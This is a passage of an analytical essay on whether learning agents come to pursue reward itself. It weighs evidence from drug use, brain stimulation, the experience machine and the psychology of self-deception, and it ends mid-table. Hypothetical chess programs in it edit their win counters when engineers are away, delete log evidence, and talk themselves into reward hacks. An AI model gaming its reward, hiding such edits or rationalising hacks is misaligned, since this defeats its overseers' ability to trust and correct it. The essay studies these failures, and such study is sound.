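Most people who use these drugs, except nicotine, never become dependent on them. The two nicotine figures differ so much partly because the first covers everyone who had ever smoked a cigarette by the time of the survey, while the second is a projection over a whole lifetime. The second study, *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, also seems to have counted heavier smokers. It included 15,918 nicotine users and 28,907 alcohol users, or 55 for every 100, whereas the earlier survey found 83 people who had tried nicotine for every 100 who had tried alcohol.

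The heroin figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, because only 1.5 per cent of Americans in the age group had tried the drug. Both surveys also miss users who had already died, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

More basically, a person can have both a drug dependence and a hard goal, or neither. A smoker can finish a medical degree, so the high figure for nicotine does little to weaken the critic's argument. Someone who tried cocaine twice and lost interest may not have given it up for a hard goal. The surveys show that a strong artificial reward usually fails to take over a person's life. That is less than the critic needs, but it is still some evidence against the view that intelligent creatures are built to chase reward.

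### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

In 1971 the US government feared that many soldiers addicted to heroin were about to come home from Vietnam, and it commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what became of them. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reviews her results. Robins drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and a second sample of 450 whose urine had tested positive for opiates. Her team interviewed 95 per cent of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and asked them for another urine sample.

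In the random sample, 34 per cent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After coming home, 10 per cent tried heroin and just under 1 per cent became addicted again. If all the men who became addicted again were among the 20 per cent who had withdrawal symptoms, about one in twenty of that group relapsed in the first year. Follow-up studies of heroin addicts treated in the United States had found that more than nine in ten went back to heroin within a year, and many people at first refused to believe Robins's findings.

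Most of the men told the interviewers that heroin was easy to find where they lived. They said they avoided it mainly because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their friends and families strongly disapproved.

These men knew what they were turning down, which seems to support the critic, but heroin was a worse bargain at home than in Vietnam. In Vietnam, a day's supply of nearly pure heroin cost about $6, and most users smoked it. At home, a $20 street bag was about 10 per cent pure, so the most efficient way to take it was injection, which had been the least popular method even in Vietnam. The men also kept using cannabis at similar rates and drank more. By the third year at home, more than one in three had serious trouble with alcohol, and this was most common among those who had used heroin.

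So some of the soldiers had swapped one intoxicant for another that was cheaper and more respectable, which is roughly what a defender of the amended rule would expect. Hall and Weier warn that people cite selected parts of Robins's work to support very different theories, which would be easy to do here. Even when heroin was pure, cheap and close at hand, about two thirds of the soldiers didn't use it, and most users took it less than daily. But the third who did use it is still a large share, and far more than used it once the price went up.

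### Levers, electrodes and sweet water

Experiments with animals allow a cleaner comparison because the experimenter controls what an animal must do or give up for each reward. The experiments that gave wireheading its name began in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let each rat switch on the current by pressing a lever. Rats with the electrode in certain places pressed hundreds of times an hour, and they stopped pressing when the experimenters cut the current. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press for food or for stimulation, and some starved.

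Drugs are easier to resist when another reward is available, at least for rats. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers eight times a day. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats first sampled both levers, so they knew what each one did. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred the sweet water.

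Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, and they raised the number of presses required for a reward from two to eight. They also tested 11 rats that had spent three weeks with access to cocaine for six hours a day and had increased their intake from about 7 to 26 milligrams. The rats still preferred the sweet water.

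Rats' preference for sweet water over cocaine depends on how much work each requires. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a follow-up study, gradually increased the work required for sweet water, up to 16 times that for cocaine, to find the point at which a rat would choose either equally often. This is more useful than asking whether animals "choose drugs", because the answer depends on what else is available and how hard it is to get. The same may be true of people. In the American survey, people who were out of work or otherwise outside the labour force had about 3.3 times the odds of a history of dependence on controlled drugs or inhalants that workers had, though some of them may have lost their jobs because of dependence.

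It would be a mistake, though, to count the rats as creatures that prefer worthwhile goals to cheap pleasure. Sweetness normally signals calories, and saccharin has none. A rat that drinks it gets the signal without the thing the signal usually accompanies, so it has turned down one hack for another. (The rats also preferred real sugar to cocaine, which suggests that they were after the taste.)

A few human patients have had electrodes of the kind Olds and Milner used. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted them in people with epilepsy and other conditions and let some of them stimulate themselves by pressing a button. In 1972 Moan and Heath described a young man whose sexual orientation they were trying to change, in a case that is now notorious. He pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. In 1986 Portenoy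 and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus that was meant to relieve chronic pain but also gave her erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, and then demanded it back.

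These cases are closer to Bach's joke than any drug is, because the current acts on the brain directly, and they ought to worry the critic more than the drug statistics do. But there are very few of them, and all the patients were ill. Patients also don't always enjoy the stimulation they press a button to get. One of Heath's patients pressed most often for a stimulation that made him almost remember something, which he found frustrating. The woman who asked her family to hide the device evidently had goals that conflicted with using it, even though she was failing to act on them.

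### Would people enter the experience machine?

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" with no side effects. It gives its users whatever experiences they like for life, and they believe those experiences are real. Nozick expected his readers to refuse it. He thought that people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that they also want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with a reality that isn't man-made. If he was right, people would turn down even a perfect drug that carried no risk of hangovers or arrest.

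People may refuse simply because they tend to favour the situation they are already in, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested for it in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and could now leave. When he told them that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. The figure was 50 per cent when he told them they were rich artists in Monaco, and 46 per cent when he told them nothing about their real lives.

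In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo bias instead of reversing it. When he asked participants a version of Nozick's original question, 84 per cent refused the machine. He then asked others to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half their life in a machine, so that neither option was the status quo. In this group, 55 per cent chose the machine.

The share choosing reality therefore fell from 84 to 45 per cent, so status quo bias could explain a little under half of the refusals. It may explain less, because Weijers's second question was also about a stranger rather than oneself, and people may be readier to prescribe pleasant illusions for others. But status quo bias can't explain why 54 per cent of De Brigard's students would leave a comfortable machine for a life they knew nothing about. About half of people seem to care about reality for its own sake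 when the question is put fairly, though the question is hypothetical and people may sound more principled in a survey than they would be in practice.

The prison version shows that most people who want to live in the real world would give that up if reality were bad enough, so they weigh it against how their lives would feel.

### How a learner could come to value pizza

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner offers an explanation for why so many people end up wanting things other than reward, even if they learn partly from it. His explanation is based on credit assignment, the step in learning that determines which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens.

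Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In Turner's example, you eat pizza with friends, and the taste releases reward in your brain. Before that, you had thoughts such as "it will be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby", and you carried out routines such as taking out your wallet. Credit assignment makes these thoughts and routines more likely in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so you become more inclined towards friends and pizza shops.

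If you had thought "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and after many such evenings you might care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but he sees no reason to expect it over other outcomes. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish in a blue room could, in principle, learn to care about blue walls, but nobody worries about that.

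He also responds to mathematical results that seem to contradict this. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy that earns the most reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table estimating how good each situation is, and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for the situations that can follow it. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world is worth 1,000 units of reward, the journey takes 30 days, and the agent discounts reward by 1 per cent a day. After enough updates, the entry for sitting at home is at least 1,000 × 0.99³⁰, or about 740, and the agent sets off unless staying at home is worth more.

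People plainly don't work like this. The proof requires the drug's high value to be in the table, and an agent that learns from experience can only put it there by trying the drug. An agent that tried everything would soon die, so real learners leave many things untried, and the proof's guarantee doesn't hold for them.

Turner concedes in a footnote that he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This is awkward for him because his own test is whether an agent picks reward without the task, and by that test most people come close to being reward optimizers about pizza. He can avoid this conclusion only if pleasure and reward are different things in the brain. He suspects they are, but says he doesn't know how the two relate.

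His theory seems most plausible for goals further from the senses. Few parents would accept the feeling of having happy children in place of actually having them, and the experience machine results suggest that at least some people sincerely hold such preferences. People may pursue only some of their goals for the reward.

### Staying away from the drug on purpose

Credit assignment explains why someone who has never tried heroin doesn't crave it, but not why they keep away from it after hearing how good it feels. Steve Byrnes, who studies learning in brains and its bearing on AI safety, explained this avoidance in a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*.

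Suppose that, early on, a learner gets reward whenever it completes its task. It might come to like completing the task, getting reward, or both, and its early experience doesn't favour any of these. Suppose it ends up liking the task, and later becomes able to understand how it learns. It then notices a situation in which it could get reward without completing the task. It can foresee that the reward there would change what it likes and make it care less about the task, so it avoids the situation. Byrnes says that he avoids highly addictive drugs for the same reason.

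This is the same reasoning as Gandhi's refusal of the pill, except that a learning process would change the agent's values instead of a pill. It also shows that an agent can deliberately stay ignorant of a reward. Thorough exploration would include trying cocaine many times and dropping an anvil on your head, but a learner with foresight can decline to do either.

The argument supports premise 2 of the doublethink objection with a human example, since the abstainer knows what the drug would do and refuses because of it. Robins's veterans fit this description fairly well. "Fear of becoming addicted" is a fear of what one would later want, although a man could also fear addiction only because it is miserable. But Byrnes's learner has to acquire its other goals before it can refuse for this reason. Turner says we should keep cocaine out of the crib until children can understand the consequences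 of addiction, and he would keep an AI away from its reward button for the same reason.

### Objections from people who expect reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the human example is strong evidence. He argued that human brains do more than search for behaviour that gets a high reward, and that these other processes may strongly affect what people end up wanting. He found it hard to explain the fear of death, or the desire for one's children to succeed, by reinforcement learning alone. If those come from somewhere else, we can learn little from them about a machine shaped only by its training. Byrnes agrees that other things matter, but he thinks reward during a person's life has an outsized influence on their goals.

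Christiano's main objection is that training should, over time, favour a policy of "do whatever I expect to be rewarded" over one of "try to complete the task". No reward function matches the intended task perfectly, so the first policy will tend to score higher if the system understands the world well, and training favours whatever scores higher. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the case of an AI that learns from human ratings. If it can nearly always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater, then small differences between reward and task occur everywhere, and the learner can't avoid them as it could avoid a single drug. Byrnes answered that other features of a training method might still favour the task-focused policy, which is possible but has to be shown for each method.

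Drugs are in one way unusually easy to resist, because they come with a name, a reputation and a criminal penalty. A person can decide once, in advance, never to take heroin, but nobody can decide in advance never to enjoy a compliment. Praise constantly differs a little from merit, and a person's goals would most easily drift towards the praise through those small gaps.

Turner gave the example of an agent that likes raspberries and has received a reward of 1 for each. A blueberry worth 100 is at the end of a maze. Turner said that a sufficiently reflective agent might avoid the maze, because eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible agent with a model of the future would go and get the blueberry. Turner answered that people recognised vices as habits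 that reinforce themselves, and avoided them, long before anyone knew about reward circuitry.

Cannell and Turner disagree because they have different planners in mind. Cannell's planner scores each future by the reward it predicts, like the reward-directed agents in the formal models. Turner's scores each future by what it has already learned to like. Both planners can foresee the blueberry and its effects, so greater foresight leads Cannell's to enter the maze and Turner's to stay out.

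In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay is about "the model-free policy gradient setting". An algorithm of this kind adjusts a policy directly, so that rewarded actions become more likely, without building a model of what actions lead to. This makes the claim easier to defend but harder to apply to people, who do picture the consequences of important choices. (The restriction is on the training method. A system trained this way might still learn to plan.)

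A rival explanation is that people who plan try to get as much reward as they can, and turn drugs down only because they are bad at it. On this account, someone considering the experience machine pictures a few vivid scenes, such as the distress of the family they would leave behind, and these feel bad enough to outweigh decades of bliss that are hard to imagine. A more capable planner would add up the bliss properly and plug in. The surveys can't rule this out, because they record what people choose and not how they decide. But the explanation fits poorly with the students who would leave the machine for an unknown life, since they had no vivid scenes from that life to picture.

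### What the human case can prove

The later harms of drugs could alone make a pure reward maximiser abstain. Suppose a person expects to live another 10,000 days and gets 4 units of pleasure a day without drugs. A drug would give them 10 units a day for the first 1,000 days, but illness and tolerance would then leave them with 1 unit a day. Over the 10,000 days, they would get 19,000 units with the drug (10,000 + 9,000) and 40,000 without it. A person who cares only about pleasure would therefore refuse the drug if they looked far enough ahead. If they looked ahead only 1,000 days, they would take it, because it would give them 10,000 units over that period instead of 4,000.

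Without the illness and the tolerance, the drug would give 100,000 units, and the far-sighted person would take it too. A machine that overwrites its own reward signal is in this situation, because the reward doesn't wear off. The drug statistics therefore can't distinguish an agent that cares about its work from a patient agent that cares about reward. Most of the reasons Robins's veterans gave (illness, arrest, an angry family) would lead both to avoid the drug.

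The experience machine is a better test because it has none of the drawbacks of drugs, and perhaps half of the people asked still prefer reality. The electrode cases point the other way, and they involve real behaviour rather than hypothetical answers, but only in a handful of patients. I think this evidence as a whole shows only that an intelligent creature that learns partly from reward can end up with goals it ranks above reward.

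That refutes the claim that intelligence by itself leads to wireheading. But unlike the superintelligent machine in Bach's claim, people can't directly adjust their own reward systems, and they have no drug that is free of side effects, so nobody has seen what most people would do with an easy, safe and permanent hack. Greater intelligence would provide the means for such a hack, but whether it would also change the motive depends on which of the two kinds of planner the agent is. Observing people of ordinary intelligence won't settle that question.

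### When everything counts as a hack

A defender of the amended rule can instead deny that people with hard goals are exceptions. One commenter in the original exchange counted feelings of self-importance as a form of human wireheading. On this view, the novelist wants admiration and the chess player wants status, and both have found a shortcut to reward that they can justify to themselves. Drugs are an easier shortcut, but the novelist and the chess player can't justify taking them.

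This is partly true. The veterans who gave up heroin and drank more had switched to a drug their families tolerated. Many people play video games that give them a sense of achievement for much less work than achievement usually takes, and few think of this as cheating.

The idea becomes hard to test when its defender applies it to every case. Suppose a woman spends ten years becoming a chess grandmaster. If she wanted status, she could have had some of it with less effort by staying the best player in a small town. The defender replies that she couldn't have justified settling for that. But if the only evidence for this is that she didn't settle, the rule no longer predicts anything, because the defender would call whatever she did the easiest shortcut she could justify. The defender can also stretch the word "reward" to cover status, meaning, love and the satisfaction of having done something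 properly, but then no choice could show that she preferred something else to reward.

To keep the rule testable, the defender has to say before seeing her choice which reward she is after, such as the esteem of other strong players, and how much effort each way of getting it takes. They also need to find out which of these ways she regards as cheating without relying on what she picks, for instance by asking her or similar players with nothing at stake. The rule then predicts that she will take the easiest route that she doesn't regard as cheating. If a faster form of chess brought the same esteem for half the work, and she saw nothing wrong with it, she would be expected to switch. If she stays with the slow game because she finds it more beautiful, the rule is wrong about her.

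The rule's wording about shortcuts one can "justify" leads to a further prediction. If people find justifications because they want the reward, then a person should judge the same act more leniently when she stands to gain from it. For example, a player might think it shabby for others to agree to a quick draw, but find good reasons for it when a draw would win her the tournament.

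## What it would take to deceive oneself

A chess player who finds good reasons for a quick draw only when the draw would win her the tournament seems to be deceiving herself. According to step 3 of the doublethink objection, an agent that treated a reward hack this way would have to be aware and unaware of the hack at the same time. Whether people can do this is an old question. Philosophers agree on little about self-deception beyond a rough definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) gives as acquiring and keeping a belief despite strong evidence against it, because of desires or emotions that favour it.

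Doublethink is more demanding. The word comes from George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949) and means "holding two contradictory beliefs in one's mind simultaneously, and accepting both of them". In the novel, a ruling Party constantly rewrites the historical record. A Party member has to know what really happened, or he would alter the wrong records, but he also has to believe that nobody altered anything, or he would feel guilty.

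The agent therefore needs the true belief to guide the lie. Suppose a chess program edits its win counter only when the engineers are away, then removes the evidence from the log. Some part of the program must be using the information that the engineers would object. A program that hacked its reward by doublethink would use that information while sincerely denying it.

### The static puzzle and the dynamic puzzle

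*Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) traces the difficulty to comparing self-deception with lying to someone else. When a shopkeeper tells a customer that a broken watch works, the shopkeeper knows the truth, the customer doesn't, and the shopkeeper misleads him on purpose. Two puzzles arise if the shopkeeper and the customer are the same person.

The static puzzle is that this person would have to believe, at the same time, that the watch works and that it doesn't. The dynamic puzzle is about how he reached that state of mind. He would have to carry out a plan to mislead himself while knowing the plan, and people rarely fall for a trick when they know exactly how it works.

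Step 3 of the doublethink objection is the static puzzle applied to hacks. The dynamic puzzle is also a problem, because an agent must see an action as a hack before it can plan to stop seeing it that way. An agent that refuses hacks would normally refuse that plan too, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

The exception is an agent that dislikes believing it is hacking. Suppose honest play is worth 3 units to a program and a hack is worth 10, but the program also has an aversion that subtracts 20. If the aversion is to hacking, deceiving itself and going ahead is worth 10 − 20, or −10, so the program plays honestly. If the aversion is to believing that it is hacking, a false belief removes the penalty and the same plan is worth 10, so the program has a motive to deceive itself. People probably have both aversions, since most of us dislike cheating and also dislike feeling like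 cheats.

### A censor, or a divided mind

One way to explain self-deception is to divide the mind into parts, so that one part misleads another. Sigmund Freud explained repression with a censor that keeps unwelcome desires from reaching the conscious mind. Jean-Paul Sartre objected that somebody who lies to himself must know, as the deceiver, "the truth which is hidden from me" as the deceived (quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare). The censor raises the same problem, because it can't hold back a desire without recognising it. It must know the desire and also hide that knowledge from itself, so the puzzle of self-deception recurs within the censor.

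Sartre's objection may be weaker against Freud than Sartre thought. Simon Boag, who has written on Freud's theory of repression, points out that Freud explicitly rejected the idea of several knowers in one mind and proposed instead that a single consciousness turns to one group of ideas and then another.

A chess program could have its own censor, a filter that deletes the note "this plan is a hack" before the planning routine can read it. Sartre's objection that a censor must know what it censors is weak if the filter only matches words, because nobody would credit a crude spam filter with knowledge. But such a filter works only if some other part of the program has already identified the hack and written the note. If the filter has to find new hacks by itself, it needs to understand plans about as well as the planner does.

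In both cases the program represents the hack, in the sense used here, because deleting the note changes which plan it chooses. It also wants the hack, in the fullest sense, if it installed the filter to get more reward. But if an engineer installed the filter by mistake, the program is badly built and has no such motive.

Donald Davidson proposed in his 1985 essay *Deception and Division* that a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs with a boundary between them. A man can believe that his wife is faithful and also believe that she isn't, as long as he never combines the two into a single contradictory belief. The parts of the mind on either side of the boundary needn't be separate agents with their own plans.

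This is enough to break step 3, which holds only for an undivided mind. But it doesn't yet produce an agent that pursues a hack without representing it. By Mele's account, Davidson thought that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it unfairly. An agent like this wants the hack, and its awareness of the hack affects what it does, so it represents the hack as well. If the informed part has no influence on the rest, the agent is in the position of the chess program whose tag sat in an unread log file. It doesn't represent the hack, but the division no longer explains why it would go after one. (Parts of an AI may also mislead the whole for reasons of their own.)

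### Bias without a plan

Mele avoids both puzzles by giving up the comparison with lying. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk when they weren't. He had deceived his son, in one ordinary sense of the word, but he believed what he said and didn't intend to mislead anyone. Mele thinks that in most self-deception, the person likewise never holds the true belief or sets out to acquire the false one.

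In one of his examples, a journal rejects a paper by a scholar called Don. Don wants the rejection to be a mistake, and as he reads the referees' comments he decides they misunderstood a crucial point. Weeks later he rereads everything in a calmer mood and sees that they were right. He had misread the evidence because of what he wanted, without first believing that the referees were right and then talking himself out of it.

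Mele offers four conditions that together suffice for self-deception. The belief is false, the person's wishes bias how they treat the relevant evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the evidence they have supports the opposite. None requires an intention to deceive or a second belief.

Self-deception can come mostly from ordinary habits of thought. People notice vivid evidence more than dull evidence, and they look for examples that confirm an idea more readily than ones that refute it. They do this even when they don't care about the answer. To cause self-deception, a wish only has to determine which idea comes to mind first or which evidence seems vivid.

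Mele supports this with an experiment that Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine could give women a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the warning didn't concern, heavy caffeine users were slightly more convinced than light users. When Kunda described a much milder danger in another study, women who were heavy users were as convinced as the others. The women who were less convinced by the first article may have looked harder for flaws in it or read it less carefully, and neither would require a plan to stay ignorant.

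People can even take each step toward self-deception on purpose without intending to deceive themselves. Mele imagines a twelve-year-old, Beth, whose father has died. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and she avoids thinking about the many times he left her at home and went to play ball with her brothers. She may end up wrongly believing that he loved her more than anyone else, although she only intended to think about something pleasant.

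One objection to Mele is that wishes don't always produce bias. Don presumably also wanted his paper to be ready before he first sent it off, but he kept revising it for another week. William Talbott argued that Don must have decided, without noticing, to deceive himself about the referee but not about whether the paper was ready. Mele replies that the difference may lie in what Don stood to lose. Sending off a bad paper would do him serious harm, while wrongly blaming a referee would do him very little, so he has a strong wish to be right only about the paper being ready. If the same is true of agents that hack their rewards, they should be most lenient in judging hacks where a mistake would do them little harm.

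Mele's account fits the amended Lebowski rule better than any account that relies on a censor. Suppose a chess program tries to increase the wins on its counter but refuses plans that it judges to be hacks. It discovers that its server awards a win whenever an opponent's connection drops, so it could collect many wins by challenging players with bad connections. Because this plan scores so highly, the program starts with the arguments for it (the rule is public, and the other players accepted it) and stops at the first one that seems good enough. It would have examined a lower-scoring plan for longer. The program now believes that the plan is legitimate, without ever having believed that it was a hack.

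In one sense the program doesn't want a hack, because it wants a particular plan without knowing that the plan is a hack. Similarly, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, because he didn't know they were the same person. But Oedipus's ignorance was bad luck, while the program's is partly the result of how much reward the plan would bring. The program will tend to pursue hacks because they bring reward, which is all the amended rule requires, and it can do this without representing them as hacks.

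This shows that such an agent is possible, but not that a superintelligent one would be like this. The program goes wrong because the value of a plan affects how carefully it checks the plan, and a better designed program might check plans equally carefully whatever their value.

### What an ideal reasoner can't expect to believe

The opposite extreme to Don is a reasoner whose wishes have no effect on how it weighs evidence. An ideal Bayesian has a credence in every claim, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and revises it by the rules of probability when evidence arrives. For such a reasoner, the credence it expects to have after looking at some evidence equals the credence it has now. If H is the claim that an action is legitimate and E is a possible result of an investigation, then

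P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the reasoner's possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that an action is legitimate, and it can run a check that is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. If a good result would raise its credence to 0.35, a bad one must lower it to 0.05, because 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.2. Equivalently, the agent expects 40 out of 200 similar actions to be legitimate. If 35 of these are among the 100 that get a good result, only 5 are left among the 100 that get a bad one.

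So an ideal Bayesian can't plan to talk itself into a hack. It can hope that its credence will rise, but it can't expect a rise on average, because then it should already hold the higher credence. Looking only for favourable arguments, as Don did, doesn't help either, because an ideal reasoner knows how it searched. If it would have found a few favourable arguments for almost any action, it learns very little from finding them.

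An agent can still make itself more likely to act by choosing what to check. Suppose it acts only if its credence that the action is legitimate reaches 0.5, and its credence is now 0.2. It looks for a check with a 40 per cent chance of raising its credence to exactly 0.5 and a 60 per cent chance of lowering it to zero. The average is still 0.2, so the check is allowed, but the agent now acts 40 per cent of the time, and half of those actions are hacks. No check could make it act more often, because the average would then be above 0.2. The agent has sought out a check that might let it act, but it has no false confidence in anything, and it knows when it acts that there's an even chance the action is a hack. A suitable check will also often be unavailable.

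The constraint covers changes of mind that come from learning, but not those that come from forgetting or damage. If the agent in the first example forgot every bad result and went back to 0.2, its average later credence would be 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.275. An edit to the agent's memory that sets its credence to 0.9 is damage rather than evidence, and the agent can predict the change.

No real reasoner is an ideal Bayesian, which would see every consequence of its beliefs as soon as it held them. A chess program, for example, spends most of its time working out what follows from rules it already knows. A person may know that she tends to come to believe whatever benefits her most. An ideal reasoner would correct for this tendency immediately, but many people don't. More intelligence may not always bring an agent closer to the ideal, since a cleverer agent is also better at finding arguments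 for a conclusion it already likes.

### Choosing to be biased

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) makes a related argument about people in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*. He has two objections to the idea that somebody might decide when to be rational and keep whichever biases would make them happiest. The first is that people don't control their beliefs directly, so nobody can decide to believe that the sky is green. The second is that choosing well would require an accurate picture of what each bias would lead to, and "you can't know the consequences of being biased, until you have already debiased yourself". The person would then have to forget that picture, and forget having forgotten it.

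His example is a driver who is happily overconfident and doesn't wear a seat belt. To know whether the happiness is worth the danger, the driver would have to know how well they drive, which would end the overconfidence. An agent that wanted to overlook only its profitable and safe hacks would have the same problem. It would have to identify the hacks and work out which were safe, and so would learn what it wanted to avoid knowing.

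Yudkowsky accepts that a person could choose to remain biased without any clear idea of the consequences, and calls this "willful stupidity". That is a good criticism of the choice, but it doesn't show that nobody makes it. An agent could know roughly that close inspection tends to reduce its reward, and inspect less, without knowing what it would have found. Yudkowsky's argument also applies only to chosen biases, and Don and Beth didn't choose to be biased. Even deliberate self-deception is possible if enough time passes, as with Mele's forgetful prankster, who writes a false entry in his own diary and believes it when he reads it weeks later.

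### Do people ever hold both beliefs?

Some psychologists have tried to show that people do hold contradictory beliefs. In 1979 Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim described an experiment that relied on most people's dislike of their own recorded voice. They played subjects fragments of speech, asked who was speaking, and measured the electrical conductivity of the skin, which tends to change when people recognise their own voice. Subjects sometimes said that a voice was not their own while their skin conductivity changed as if it was. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people held both beliefs, were unaware of one, and had a motive for being unaware of it.

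Mele doubts that a change in the skin is a sign of belief. A person's body may respond to a familiar sound before the person has reached any conclusion about it. Mele also cites a 1983 study by Douglas and Gibbins, who got similar results when they played people the voices of acquaintances. The subjects who heard their own voices may have found them familiar without believing, at any level, that the voices were theirs.

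A skin response also has no obvious effect on what people do next, so it is a poor model for a represented hack. A stroke patient whom Danica Mijović-Prelec and colleagues studied in 1994 is a better one. He seemed unaware of anything on his left. When they asked him whether a target was present, he denied seeing targets on his left, but he answered much faster than when there was no target. They inferred that he had noticed the target and knew there was no point in searching further. If so, the information affected his search while he denied having it. But his brain was injured, and it isn't clear that he had any motive for the denial.

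(The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because a liar who believes the lie doesn't sweat or look shifty. Mele points out that a hidden true belief would be no help with this, and might itself cause the sweating. If natural selection favoured convincing liars, it should have favoured people who held only the false belief.)

The experiment that is hardest for Mele to explain comes from *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). Quattrone and Tversky asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. They then told the students that there were two types of heart, one of which meant a longer life, and that exercise affected tolerance of cold differently in each type. Some heard that exercise would increase tolerance in people with the better type, and others heard that it would reduce it. After a minute on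 an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water.

According to the Stanford University News Service, most participants changed how long they kept their arm in the water in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, and most denied trying to. Keeping an arm in water does nothing for the heart, so they were producing evidence of good health without improving their health. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied trying believed their denial, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried.

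Mele accepts that the students tried and that they sincerely denied trying, but he thinks the hidden belief explains nothing. The students wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one, which is enough to account for the change. People can act for a reason without having a belief about why they are acting.

The minority of students who admitted afterwards that they had tried to influence the result were pessimistic about their hearts. We would expect this from the dynamic puzzle, since the trick didn't work for people who knew they were using it.

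Later experiments suggest that self-deception depends on doubt about what caused the behaviour. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, ran four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen. They told some participants that going fast was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when the feedback on their speed was vague, but not when it gave precise values. *Effort denial in self-deception*, which describes a similar experiment on women's tolerance of pain, explains self-deception by proposing that people partly believe they chose an action freely and partly believe they had no control over it, and that they favour whichever belief is more convenient.

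The person has some credence in each explanation and adjusts those credences unfairly, which is neither doublethink nor complete ignorance. If agents that hack their rewards are at all similar, they would find it easier to excuse a hack under vague instructions than under an exact rule.

### One part acts and another draws conclusions

Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec, two researchers at MIT, were not satisfied with Mele's explanation of the cold water experiment. They point out that the students manufactured evidence as well as interpreting it unfairly. Whatever made them keep an arm in the water for longer had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long would look good.

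Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, therefore divide the mind in two. An actor chooses what to do or say, and an interpreter watches the choice and works out what it reveals about the person. The interpreter has no stake in the answer and only tries to be accurate. But the actor cares about the verdict, so good news counts as a benefit of acting in a way that would produce it. In simplified form, the actor maximises

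outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility,

where outcome utility is what the action itself brings, diagnostic utility is how good the resulting news is, and λ is the weight the actor gives to news.

The model has three levels of belief. Deep belief guides the actor, stated belief is what the person says, and experienced belief is what the interpreter concludes. Self-deception succeeds if the interpreter takes the statement at face value. If the interpreter knows that the actor wants good news, it discounts the statement, but the actor may still have a reason to make it.

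Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with something one of them witnessed. A doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend joked that she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, but even if she didn't, saying it at least left the matter open, whereas admitting that she would not finish would have been convincing evidence against her.

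In a test of the model, 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean script classified 100 Korean characters as more "male" or more "female". An answer was correct if it matched the majority view of an earlier group, and each correct answer earned 2 cents. In a second round, the students guessed whether the next character would be more "male" or more "female" before they saw it, and then classified it. Each correct guess also earned 2 cents. The characters came in random order, so a correct guess could only be luck, and the students got no feedback until the end.

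A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding that it looked male didn't make the guess correct, and it risked the payment for the classification. The three best performers also received a $40 bonus, based on the accuracy of their classifications in one group and of their guesses in the other.

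The table compares two kinds of changes students made to their first-round classifications. Some changes made a wrong guess look right. Others contradicted a guess that had matched the first-round classification, and these measure ordinary inconsistency.

| What the bonus rewarded | Changed the classification to fit the guess | Changed the classification against the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
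| Accurate classifications | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

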